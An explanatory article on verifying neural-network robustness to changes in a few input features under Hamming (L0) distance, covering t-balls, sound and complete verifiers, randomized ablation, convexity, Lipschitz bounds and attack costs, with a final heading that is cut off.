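# Guaranteeing that a neural network withstands changes to a few inputs: Hamming distance and robustness verification

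## What does a Hamming-distance robustness guarantee promise?

A robustness guarantee for a neural network is a proof that changes of a stated kind and size cannot alter the network's answer on a given input. Researchers want such proofs because an attacker can often make a trained network misclassify an image with slight changes that leave it looking much the same to a person. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Most of the literature measures the size of a change by how far the input values move. Hamming distance instead counts how many values change, so a Hamming-distance guarantee lets each changed value move anywhere in its range.

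Hamming distance is named after Richard Hamming, who used it in his work on error-correcting codes. Machine learning papers mostly call it the L0 distance. It is a suitable measure when an attacker controls a few pixels of an image or a few words of a message, though it ignores how visible each change is. Many programs can prove robustness to small changes in every pixel, but according to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), very little work deals with arbitrary changes to a few pixels.

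### The margin and the ball

A classifier takes an input x with n features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so n is 784. Each feature is a brightness between 0 and 1, and there are ten classes. The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's. The prediction stays the same as long as every margin is positive. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), therefore treats verification as an optimisation problem. For each rival class, we find the smallest margin that any allowed input produces, and check that it is above zero.

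It remains to say which inputs are allowed. Let D be the set of valid inputs. For two inputs x and z,

d(x, z) = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ zᵢ

is their Hamming distance, and

Bₜ(x) = { z in D : d(x, z) ≤ t }

is the t-ball of x, the set of everything an attacker can reach by changing at most t features. The network is locally robust on this ball if it gives every member the same label as x. The maximum safe radius of x is the largest t for which that holds, and Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built an early verification method around it. Nothing in the definition requires the label to be right. A network that calls every image a seven is as robust as a network can be, which is why evaluations usually count only images that the network classifies correctly.

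In general, the ball is a union of flat pieces, one for each way of choosing t features out of n, and it is not convex. For example, take an all-black image with three pixels, (0, 0, 0), where each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1. The valid images fill a cube, with the original at one corner. If t = 2, at least one pixel must stay black, so the ball is the union of the three faces that meet at that corner. It contains (1, 1, 0) but not (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which is barely distinguishable from black, because all three of its pixels have changed. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, draw the same case with the original at the centre of the cube, where the three pieces are square slices that cross in the middle.

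Suppose there is a single rival class and the margin against it is 1 − 0.6x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.5x₃. Changing one pixel lowers the margin to no less than 0.4. With two changes, the lowest margin is 0.1 on the face where the third pixel stays black and 0.2 on the face where the first does, so both faces are safe. On the remaining face, the margin falls to −0.1 at the image (1, 0, 1) and the prediction flips, so the maximum safe radius is 1. This one counterexample is enough to refute robustness at t = 2, whereas a proof would have had to cover all three faces.

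To verify that a network withstands changes to up to t pixels, it is enough to check every set of exactly t pixels, since each set also covers changes to fewer of its pixels. A 28 by 28 image has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ sets of six. At one millisecond per set, checking them all would take half a year for t = 4, 77 years for t = 5 and about 10,000 years for t = 6. Every practical method therefore has to avoid checking the sets one at a time.

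### What counts as one change

Hamming-distance robustness refers to two rather different problems, depending on whether the features are binary or continuous. If they are binary, changing a pixel means flipping it, so the choice of pixels fully determines the altered image. In the three-pixel example, the ball for t = 2 then consists of seven of the cube's eight corners, all except (1, 1, 1). *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) works in this setting. It marks the flipped pixels with a mask of zeros and ones, and the verifier searches for the mask with the fewest ones that changes the output. If the features are continuous, the choice of pixels only selects a face, and the verifier must handle the infinitely many images on it.

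A pixel in a stored photograph can take only finitely many values, about 16.8 million in a 24-bit colour image. Verifiers usually treat the range as continuous. Their proofs still hold for stored images, because a proof that covers every value in an interval also covers the values a file can hold. Since a grey pixel can take more values than a black-and-white one, "robust to five pixels" is a much stronger claim for grey images.

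Each pixel in a colour image consists of three numbers, or channels, so changes can be counted by pixel or by channel. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a pixel once however many of its channels differ, while others count every channel that differs. A proof for t pixels also covers any change to t channels, since t channels touch at most t pixels. A proof for t channels, however, covers only t/3 whole pixels, rounded down. This difference can badly distort comparisons. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a competing method's median guarantee of 1 covered one channel of one pixel, while Levine and Feizi's median of 16 covered all the channels of 16 pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, compared their proofs with attacks but left the attack program σ-zero out of their colour-image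 tests because it counts each channel separately.

### Proofs and attacks

A proof method is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) applies these terms from logic to neural networks. A sound verifier never certifies an input that some allowed change would push into another class. A guarantee requires soundness, whereas completeness depends largely on how much computation one is willing to use. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the input is safe. If it is negative, the verifier answers "not verified", which means that either an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose.

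A complete verifier solves the minimisation exactly, so it decides every case given enough time. Deng and colleagues prove that their verifier, FocusBranch, is sound and complete, provided that the exact solver it calls on the hardest subproblems is too. But they run it with a limit of half an hour per image on most networks, and an image that reaches the limit stays undecided.

A robustness guarantee may also not hold for the network as deployed. Verifiers that are sound in theory bound the output that exact arithmetic would give, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, constructed networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. These networks were deliberately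 built to defeat verification, so the result does not show that ordinary networks violate their certificates by accident, but it is a good reason not to rely on a certificate alone for a network from an untrusted source.

Some guarantees hold only with a stated confidence, and these typically apply to a modified classifier. Levine and Feizi make many copies of an image, each showing only k randomly chosen pixels, have a base network label every copy, and return the majority vote. The guarantee applies to this smoothed classifier, not to the base network run on the whole image. With k = 45 on MNIST, the smoothed classifier labels 96.7% of the test images correctly and has a median guarantee of 8 pixels.

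There are too many ways to keep 45 pixels out of 784 to check them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote from 10,000 random copies, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is an upper limit on the risk that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. If the estimate of the vote is sound, the certificate covers every possible change of the stated size, so the 5% is not an attacker's chance of success. When Levine and Feizi repeated the certification with 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the limit fell to 0.1% and the median guarantees on MNIST and ImageNet did not change.

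An adversarial example with k changed pixels shows that the maximum safe radius is at most k − 1, and a proof for t pixels shows that it is at least t. A failed attack gives no bound, because a better one may succeed. On the smoothed MNIST classifier, Levine and Feizi's attack achieved, at its strongest, a median of 31 changed pixels, while the median certificate was 8. The maximum safe radius for a typical image lies somewhere in that range.

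Deng and colleagues first search for attacks, then try to verify only the images for which the search found none. One of their test networks, fully connected with 1,000 neurons, classified 99 of 100 MNIST images correctly. At t = 5, the search found adversarial examples for 31 of these, and FocusBranch proved 47 robust. For the other 21, the initial search found no attack and FocusBranch produced no proof.

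### One image, a test set or every input

A local guarantee concerns one input, but it is useful even when an attacker may already have changed that input. Suppose the network is robust on the t-ball around the image it receives, and the attacker changed at most t pixels. Because Hamming distance is symmetric, the original image lies in that ball, so the network gives it the same label.

Researchers describe a whole network by combining local results over a test set. Ruan and colleagues average the maximum safe radius and call the result global robustness. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the share of inputs that a verifier certifies. Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy at t, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least t. They also report the median certified radius, counting a misclassified image as minus infinity.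 If two of five images are misclassified and the other three have radii 1, 2 and 3, the median is therefore 1, not 2. These statistics all describe a sample. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen stress in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) that robustness around any collection of inputs does not imply robustness around an input outside it.

No useful classifier can have a Hamming-distance guarantee for all inputs at once, even at t = 1, as Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. The reason is simple when every combination of feature values is a valid input. If two inputs have different labels, we can turn one into the other by replacing one feature at a time. At some step the label changes, and the inputs just before and after that step differ in only one feature, so both have a maximum safe radius of 0. The only exception is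 a classifier that gives every input the same label.

This argument shows that fragile inputs exist somewhere, but many of the inputs between the two images may be meaningless mixtures of them. It does not invalidate a proof of robustness for a particular photograph. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they conclude from it that efforts to certify robustness are futile and that claims of robust networks are mistaken. The argument does show that robustness on the test images does not establish robustness in general, though some papers infer one from the other.

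There are two ways to weaken the requirement so that a network can meet it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra output that means "cannot certify", and requires only that two nearby inputs never receive two different ordinary labels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen restrict the guarantee to confident predictions. If the predicted class's score exceeds every other class's by at least δ, no allowed change may alter the prediction. They compute the smallest δ for which this is true. In one experiment on an MNIST network, their verifier found within three hours the exact confidence above which blackening a 3 by 3 square at the centre of the image could not change the prediction from 2 to 3. That result covers every possible input, but only one fixed set of nine pixels, whereas a t-ball with t = 9 allows any nine to change.

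There is no agreed definition of "global" robustness, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), so readers should check which meaning a paper uses. Guarantees for all inputs also take far more computation than local ones. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which proposes a faster method, reports that earlier confidence-based verifiers built on satisfiability solvers could handle only tens of neurons, while tools for local robustness handle thousands.

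## What does counting changed features miss?

A Hamming-distance guarantee and an L∞ guarantee cover very different changes. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any one pixel, so an L∞ guarantee with radius ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. If an MNIST image has no fully white pixels, we can brighten all 784 pixels by 1/255, the smallest step the stored file can record. Hardly anyone would notice, and the L∞ distance is only 1/255, but the Hamming distance is 784, the largest possible. If we instead turn a single pixel from black to white, the Hamming distance is only 1, but the L∞ distance is also 1, the largest possible when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

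So neither guarantee implies the other. A proof for 783 changed pixels would not cover the slight brightening. An L∞ proof covers the white pixel only if its radius is 1, and a ball of that radius contains every image, so the network would have to give all of them the same label. L1 and L2 guarantees fall between these two, and one with a large enough radius also covers changes to a few pixels.

Some harmless changes are large in both Hamming distance and L∞ distance. Suppose an image of a white vertical stroke on a black background, two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, shifts one pixel to the right. The left column of the stroke turns black and a new column on the right turns white, which gives a Hamming distance of 40 and an L∞ distance of 1. People are not very sensitive to displaced pixels. In an experiment in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), 93 people saw photographs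 next to versions with slightly displaced pixels, for two seconds per pair. They picked the altered version as more realistic in 47% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Text has the same problem, because inserting a word at the start of a sentence moves every later word. The usual remedy is to measure edit distance instead.

### Where counting suits the problem

Hamming distance is a natural choice when the number of changed features is limited but the size of each change is not. A dead pixel in a camera outputs the same value whatever the scene, so its error can be as large as the whole brightness range. A speck of dirt on the sensor has a similar effect on a small group of pixels. No adversary chooses which pixels are affected, so a proof that covers the worst possible t pixels is stronger than these faults require.

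The same reasoning applies to an attacker who controls a few fields of a record. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) studies models that classify rows of a table, such as bank transactions. In its fraud-detection test, the attacker can change three features: the type of payment card, the email domain and the type of device. Changes to these features have no meaningful size, so a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone can't be called small or large.

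Other distances, such as L2, can still be computed for categories. Software usually stores a category as a list of zeros with a single 1 (a one-hot code), so a switch between any two categories has an L2 distance of √2, about 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that this distance is large and fixed, while a much smaller numerical change may deceive the model just as well. Treating the codes as ordinary numbers can also produce invalid values. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied HopSkipJumpAttack, an attack designed for images, to 1,000 records of network traffic. Each record has exactly one connection state, so the entries for that feature should add up to 1,000. The attack produced values as high as 247,739, whereas a constrained version produced only valid categories.

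Ruan and colleagues also suggest that black-box attackers, who can query a network but cannot see its parameters, can change several pixels more easily than nearly all of them. This is not very convincing, because someone who uploads an image file can alter 784 pixels as easily as one, and HopSkipJumpAttack is a black-box method that does not restrict the number of pixels. How easily attackers can change pixels depends on which parts of the input they can reach, not on what they know about the network. Ruan and colleagues are more convincing when they note that changing a single pixel is enough to fool several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, so even a guarantee for t = 1 rules out a real attack.

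### What people see

Ruan and colleagues also argue that Hamming distance is a good approximation to human perception. They cite an experiment with 349 participants and report that nearly all recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels changed, and that 90% did when fewer than 14.29% were changed. These percentages correspond to 44 and 112 pixels for MNIST, and 57 and 146 for CIFAR-10.

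The experiment, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), supports rather less than this. It used only MNIST digits, so the CIFAR-10 figures are the same percentages applied to a 1,024-pixel image. Participants recruited online judged whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. They labelled 95.3% of the unaltered images correctly. When an attack had raised chosen pixels to full brightness, they labelled 90% of the images correctly if it had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% if it had changed more. The 90% is therefore a share of images, not of participants, and there is no threshold at 5.61% in the written results.

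The study shows that people can usually still read the digit. Papernot and colleagues conclude that people also fail to see the changes, but nobody asked the participants whether an image looked altered. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, later showed 200 people 100 digits altered in this way and asked which other digit the machine had mistaken each one for. Eighty-nine percent of the participants did better than chance, which would hardly be possible if the changes were invisible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey that asked 330 people directly whether each image was altered, but it varied the strength of the change, up to 8/255, and not the number of pixels changed.

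For a robustness guarantee, whether people can still recognize the image matters more than whether they notice the change, because the label should stay the same only if the true class does. Another limitation of the study is that its attack chose pixels to fool a network, so the results provide little evidence about changes chosen to alter what people see. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested such changes. It altered MNIST digits under both the L0 and the L∞ norm to try to change their true class, and 40 people judged the results. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) then produced such images within the norm bounds of robust MNIST models, including certified ones, and the models' labels disagreed with those that people gave.

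Adding a bar of ten or so white pixels to the top of a 1 can turn it into a 7. If the bar changes at most ten pixels, a network with a certificate for t = 10 on the original image must also classify the new image as a 1. That answer is wrong even though the proof is correct, so a larger certified radius is not always an improvement.

### Unequal costs

A white pixel in a dark corner is glaring, while a slightly lighter pixel in a patch of grass is not, and Hamming distance counts each as one change. How much this matters depends on whether anyone is looking. Kireev and colleagues argue that for tabular data, visibility is often beside the point. A fraudster who evades the detector with a transaction of $2,000 instead of $200 has made an obvious change and a larger profit. They propose measuring what the attack costs:

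c(x, z) = c₁(x₁, z₁) + … + cₙ(xₙ, zₙ),

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i from one value to the other, and is zero if the feature stays the same. Hamming distance is the special case in which every change costs 1. Prices can also depend on the direction of the change, which no distance allows, since a distance is symmetric.

For the fraud detector, Kireev and colleagues estimate that a new device type costs an attacker $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a new payment card $20. A guarantee for t = 1 therefore covers changing the card, which costs $20, but not changing both the device type and the email domain, which has a Hamming distance of 2 and costs $0.30. In their loan-application data, changing the weekday of the application costs $0.10, changing the applicant's level of education costs $1,000, and each round of a scheme that raises the applicant's credit score costs $10,000.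 These are rough estimates for hypothetical attackers, partly based on darknet prices, but the differences are so large that the exact values hardly matter.

A Hamming guarantee still puts a lower bound on the cost of an attack. If a network withstands any t changes, every successful attack must change at least t + 1 features, so it costs at least as much as the t + 1 cheapest changes together. For the fraud detector, this bound is $0.30 when t = 1 and $20.30 when t = 2. To protect against an attacker with one dollar, we would therefore need t = 2, although this also requires robustness to combinations that include a new card, which that attacker cannot afford.

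Features also differ in whether an attacker can change them. If the defender knows which ones are exposed, leaving them out of the model trivially guarantees robustness to any number of changes. Kireev and colleagues used such a model as a baseline. Leaving out the exposed features lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% for detecting automated Twitter accounts and from 75.5% to 68.5% for detecting fraud. A t-ball guarantee is more useful when the attacker can reach only a few features and the defender does not know which.

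More recent work has mostly developed cost-aware attacks rather than proofs. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) notes that L∞ and L2 attacks may change many features, while L0 attacks may change a few by any amount. Its attack keeps both the number of changed features and the size of the changes small, without needing a list of what each change costs. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a black-box attack for tables that mix numbers and categories, and discusses a general cost function with some features fixed. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, still limits attacks by L∞ distance. It presents this as a stress test, not a complete model of economic costs, and calls for budgets in money.

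*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides proofs for mixed inputs. Its certificates cover changes within two limits: a number of changes to the discrete part of the input, such as words or categories, and an L2 distance for the continuous part, such as an image or numerical fields. The paper proves that two separate certificates cannot in general simply be combined. For example, suppose the margin is 1, and changes within either limit alone can lower it by 0.6. The network withstands each kind of change, but an attacker who uses both can bring the margin down to −0.2. The method therefore bounds the joint effect. It still gives every discrete change the same weight, so it does not account for some changes being harder to make than others.

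### Features that change together

Hamming distance also treats features as independent, but in real data some cannot change alone. Ben-Tov and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector whose features include the percentage of a web page's links that are empty and the percentage that lead to other sites. If an attack sets the first percentage to 100% and leaves the second at 20%, no real page matches the result.

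Because of such links between features, the t-ball may contain impossible inputs, and a verifier may then reject a network because of a counterexample that nobody could build. A proof that succeeds is still valid. More dangerously, if one edit to a web page changes three features at once, a guarantee for t = 1 or t = 2 does not cover even that single edit. A guarantee could instead count how many families of correlated features change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, describes an attack called FENCE that sorts features into such families and updates each family together.

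The links between features do not reliably protect a model. Earlier work reported success rates of at most 60% for attacks that had to respect rules inferred from the data, and concluded that the rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a better attack with the same type of rules and reached 87.6%.

The red, green and blue channels of a pixel form the most familiar group. Suppose the margin on a colour image is 1, changing any channel of any pixel can lower it by up to 0.3, and these effects add up. Changing three channels can lower the margin to 0.1, and changing four can lower it to −0.2, so the maximum safe radius is 3 if we count channels. If we count pixels, the radius is 1, because changing one pixel can lower the margin by 0.9 and changing two can lower it by 1.8. If the network instead ignores green and blue, and each red value can still lower the margin by up to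 0.3, the radius is 3 by either count. In general, a radius of r pixels corresponds to a radius of between r and 3r + 2 channels, and finding the exact value requires further analysis of the network.

Categories raise the same issue, because switching a one-hot encoded field from one category to another changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. A proof that covers changes to t entries therefore covers changes to only t/2 such fields, rounded down.

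### Patches

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a compact block of pixels. A patch of m by m pixels changes at most m² pixels, so a guarantee for t = m² covers every such patch. It also covers every other set of m² pixels, however scattered, which makes it much harder to obtain than a guarantee for patches alone. A 28 by 28 image has 576 positions for a 5 by 5 patch, but about 10⁴⁷ sets of 25 pixels.

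Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, show how much a guarantee weakens when it ignores that the changed pixels are adjacent. Their classifier votes over partly hidden copies of an image. In their example, the image is 8 by 8 pixels, the patch is 3 by 3, and each copy shows four pixels. If the four are random, 46.3% of the possible copies include at least one pixel of the patch. If they form a 2 by 2 block, which may wrap around the edges of the image, 25% do (16 of 64 positions). The attacker can change only the votes of these copies, so a class is certain to keep its majority if its original share of the vote exceeds 50% plus the share of affected copies. That threshold is 96.3% with scattered pixels and 75% with blocks. Defences built for patches exploit this difference.

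General Hamming certificates cover only small patches. Levine and Feizi used randomised ablation to obtain a median guarantee of 8 pixels on MNIST, which covers a 2 by 2 patch but not a 3 by 3 one, and of 16 pixels on ImageNet, which covers a 4 by 4 patch. LaVAN, a patch attack, reduces accuracy on ImageNet to zero with a 42 by 42 pixel patch, about 2% of a 299 by 299 image. A Hamming guarantee would need t = 1,764 to cover that patch.

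## Is differentiability the reason most verifiers use other norms?

Researchers often say that Hamming distance is neglected because it lacks a useful derivative. In the 2018 version of their paper, Ruan and colleagues call the reason "mainly technical". Programs that search for adversarial examples compute a gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to push the network towards a mistake, then change the image accordingly. Ruan and colleagues argue that this works only if the change to the input is continuous and differentiable, and that the L1, L2 and L∞ norms meet this condition while L0 does not. Levine and Feizi also call the missing derivative a challenge, but add that attacks for this distance exist. In *σ-zero* (2025), Cinà, Villani and colleagues write that L0 attacks remain the least studied because the constraint is both non-convex and non-differentiable.

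These explanations are all about attacks, and a verifier does not necessarily need the same mathematics. In the version they published in 2019, Ruan and colleagues present the missing derivative as an obstacle to finding attacks, and say separately that verifiers designed for other distances are inefficient for Hamming distance. The verifiers they list solve logical constraints, solve MILPs, search exhaustively, or compute with whole sets of possible values, and none of these techniques follows the gradient of a distance.

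### What the missing derivative affects

A grey pixel with an original value of 0.5 adds 0 to the Hamming distance if its new value is also 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at 0.5, where the function jumps. If an attacker has changed 100 pixels and wants to change fewer, the gradient of the distance doesn't indicate which ones to restore. The L1 norm adds the size of the change instead, so its slope at any changed value gives the direction back to the original.

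The explanation is therefore reasonable for attacks, but differentiability is not quite what separates the norms. The 2018 claim that the L1, L2 and L∞ norms are differentiable is false. The L1 norm has a kink at 0.5, and it lacks a derivative at every image that keeps at least one pixel of the original. These are exactly the images at which Hamming distance jumps. The L2 norm lacks a derivative at the original image, and the L∞ norm lacks one wherever two pixels tie for the largest change. The advantage of these three norms is that they are continuous and have informative slopes.

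Kinks do little harm in practice. Most networks that verifiers handle have many kinks because they use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes a generalised gradient that covers such functions. It applies only where a small change in the input causes a proportionately small change in the output, so it does not cover jumps.

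A verifier uses the distance only to decide which inputs belong to the neighbourhood. It then bounds the network's output over that set, and never differentiates the distance. We can check how much differentiability matters by restoring it. For their attack, Cinà and colleagues replace the count of changed features with a smooth approximation,

δ₁²/(δ₁² + 0.001) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + 0.001),

where δᵢ is the change in feature i. This function has a derivative everywhere. Now take an image with two black pixels and consider all the images for which the smooth count is at most 1. Turning either pixel white gives a count of 0.999, so both of these images belong to the set. The image halfway between them, with both pixels at 0.5, has a count of 1.992 and does not. The set is still not convex, and a verifier gains nothing from the smoothness.

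The usual norms also show that verifiers don't need smoothness. Most verifiers are designed for boxes, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note. An L∞ ball is a box with edges and corners, while an L2 ball has a smooth surface.

The missing gradient may still have discouraged work on L0 verifiers indirectly, since researchers mostly build verifiers to rule out known kinds of attack. If it kept L0 attacks rare, it may also have kept interest in L0 proofs low. This is a guess about how the field developed, and it would not explain why L0 proofs are hard to obtain.

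### Why the ball is not convex

The L0 norm is not actually a norm, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A norm must grow in proportion to the change it measures. If a black pixel changes from 0 to 0.4 and we then double the change to 0.8, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms all double, but the number of changed pixels stays at 1. Hamming distance is still a proper distance, because it satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z.

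The ball of a norm is convex because norms scale. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Let u and v be two changes whose norm is at most r. By the triangle inequality, the norm of their midpoint, (u + v)/2, is at most the norm of u/2 plus the norm of v/2. Because a norm scales, each of these is at most r/2, so the midpoint is also in the ball. The same reasoning works for every other point on the line.

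Halving a change to a feature still leaves that feature changed, so it still counts towards the Hamming distance. The midpoint of two inputs that each differ from the original in t features can therefore differ from it in up to 2t. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each differ from a black image in one pixel, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0), differs in two, so the ball for t = 1 is not convex. A similar pair exists for every t below n. At t = n, every feature may change, so the ball is the entire input space, which is a box.

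### What each kind of verifier needs

Linear bound propagation requires the smallest value of a linear function over the neighbourhood. This is easy to find for a box, because each pixel can move independently to whichever end of its interval lowers the function. The smallest box that contains a t-ball is the entire input space, because any pixel may change to any value. A verifier that uses this box in place of the t-ball can fail to prove a true guarantee. For example, with the earlier margin of 1 − 0.6x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.5x₃, changing one pixel of a black image leaves a margin of at least 0.4, but the lowest margin in the box is −0.4.

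The same problem arises for text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that if any word may change, the box contains every sentence of the same length. Earlier verifiers avoided this by allowing only a few synonyms for each word. However, bound propagation can work without a box if it has the minimum of a linear function over the allowed inputs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compute this minimum exactly for the t-ball with a similar amount of computation, even though the ball is not convex.

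Convex relaxation passes the neighbourhood to a solver that accepts only convex sets. The t-ball is not convex, so the verifier must replace it with a larger set, ideally its convex hull, which for t = 1 includes (0.5, 0.5, 0). The extra images do not change the minimum of a linear function, but they can change the minimum of a neural network, which is not linear. If a network misclassifies (0.5, 0.5, 0) but no image with a single changed pixel, it is robust for t = 1, yet no sound proof over the whole hull can succeed.

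MILP solvers do not need a convex set, and neither do SAT solvers, which decide whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Both allow variables that can only be 0 or 1, so giving each feature one such variable and limiting their sum to at most t describes exactly which sets of features can change. These solvers can be slow, because they may have to consider a huge number of combinations.

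A smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, and the noise must suit the distance used to measure changes to the image. The most common method adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. Few votes can change if noisy copies of the altered image closely resemble noisy copies of the original. With Gaussian noise, this resemblance depends only on the L2 length of the alteration. Turning one black pixel white has length 1, which is four standard deviations if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the two groups of copies barely overlap.

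We can calculate what this does to the guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the standard Gaussian certificate as the strongest known for the L2 norm. Its radius is

r = s · Φ⁻¹(p),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. Suppose s is 0.25 and we use 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. Even if all the copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. No image can therefore receive a certificate that covers turning a black pixel white. Raising s to 1 increases the maximum radius to 3.8, enough for 14 grey pixels, but the noise is then as large as the whole brightness range and hides much of the image.

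Levine and Feizi avoid the problem by hiding pixels, since the size of an alteration makes no difference to a copy that hides it.

Non-convexity is only part of the obstacle. Suppose an attacker may change any t pixels, each by at most 0.01. The set of allowed images is still not convex, but it fits inside an L∞ ball of radius 0.01, and ordinary verifiers can often prove robustness over a box that small. Suppose instead that the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only t pixels that we know in advance. The allowed images then form a box in which those t pixels vary freely and the rest are fixed, so we can again use a box verifier directly. The t-ball is difficult because the attacker can both choose which pixels to change and change them over their full range.

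### The largest effect of one feature

Lipschitz methods rely on a constant K, chosen so that the margin never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Dividing the margin by K gives a certified radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this argument for the L2 norm, with a network whose layers never increase the distance between two inputs.

The same argument works for Hamming distance and requires no derivative. Let m(x) be the margin at x, and let K be the most that changing a single feature can alter the margin:

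K = max |m(y) − m(y′)|, over all valid inputs y and y′ with d(y, y′) = 1.

If z differs from x in t features, we can turn x into z by changing those features one at a time. Each step lowers the margin by at most K, so

m(z) ≥ m(x) − tK.

The network is therefore robust at x to t changes whenever tK is smaller than m(x). For instance, if the margin is 5 and K is 2, two changes leave a margin of at least 1, and the certified radius is 2.

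Measuring each feature's effect only at x would not be enough. Suppose the margin is 1 − 2x₁x₂ and both pixels start at 0. Changing either pixel alone has no effect, but changing both lowers the margin to −1. The definition of K includes the step from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which lowers the margin by 2, so K is 2 and the certified radius is 0. This certificate is sound but too conservative, because the maximum safe radius is 1.

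The derivatives that can help bound K are those of the network, not of the distance. For a differentiable function on a convex domain, Luo and colleagues give the L2 constant as the greatest length of the gradient. For Hamming distance, slopes can greatly exaggerate the risk. If the margin falls steadily by 0.5 as a pixel goes from 0.500 to 0.501, and is flat everywhere else, the slope there has magnitude 500, but no change to that pixel can lower the margin by more than 0.5.

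Abad Rocamora and colleagues apply a Lipschitz argument to the Levenshtein distance, which also counts changes. It is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. They use a related distance for the layers inside the network, because those layers output sequences of numerical vectors rather than text. They bound how much each layer can stretch this distance and multiply the bounds. One factor depends on the largest distance between the network's vectors for any two characters, since an attacker may choose the worst replacement.

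They also train their classifiers to keep the overall constant at 1. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, their method verifies 38.80% of the test texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2, counting only texts that the classifier labels correctly. It runs the network once per text and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. So Lipschitz methods can work with a distance that has no gradient, but the guarantees cover very few changes.

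The certified radii are small because K is usually large compared with the margin. K is a maximum over all valid inputs, so one very sensitive image, even a meaningless one, limits the certified radius of every other image. For example, if changing one pixel reduces some image's margin from 6 to 0, K is at least 6. An image with a margin of 5 then gets a certified radius of 0, even if its maximum safe radius is 20. We could take the maximum only over inputs near x, but that requires searching the t-ball, which we were trying to avoid.

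Single pixels also matter a great deal near ordinary images. Cinà and colleagues attacked two MNIST networks trained against L2 and L∞ attacks. Their median attack changed 16 of the 784 pixels on one network and nine on the other. If nine changes reduce an image's margin to zero, at least one must reduce it by a ninth or more. A Lipschitz certificate for that image can then cover at most eight pixel changes, and will probably cover far fewer.

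For a large network, K is too hard to compute, so verifiers use an upper bound. The simplest bound multiplies the layers' constants, but Hu and colleagues warn that it can be very loose, because the worst case for one layer may not coincide with the worst case for the next. Using a separate constant for each feature gives a somewhat better bound. The margin then falls by at most the sum of the t largest constants, which helps if a few pixels have far more influence than the rest, but not much if hundreds have a similar effect.

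### What ordinary certificates cover

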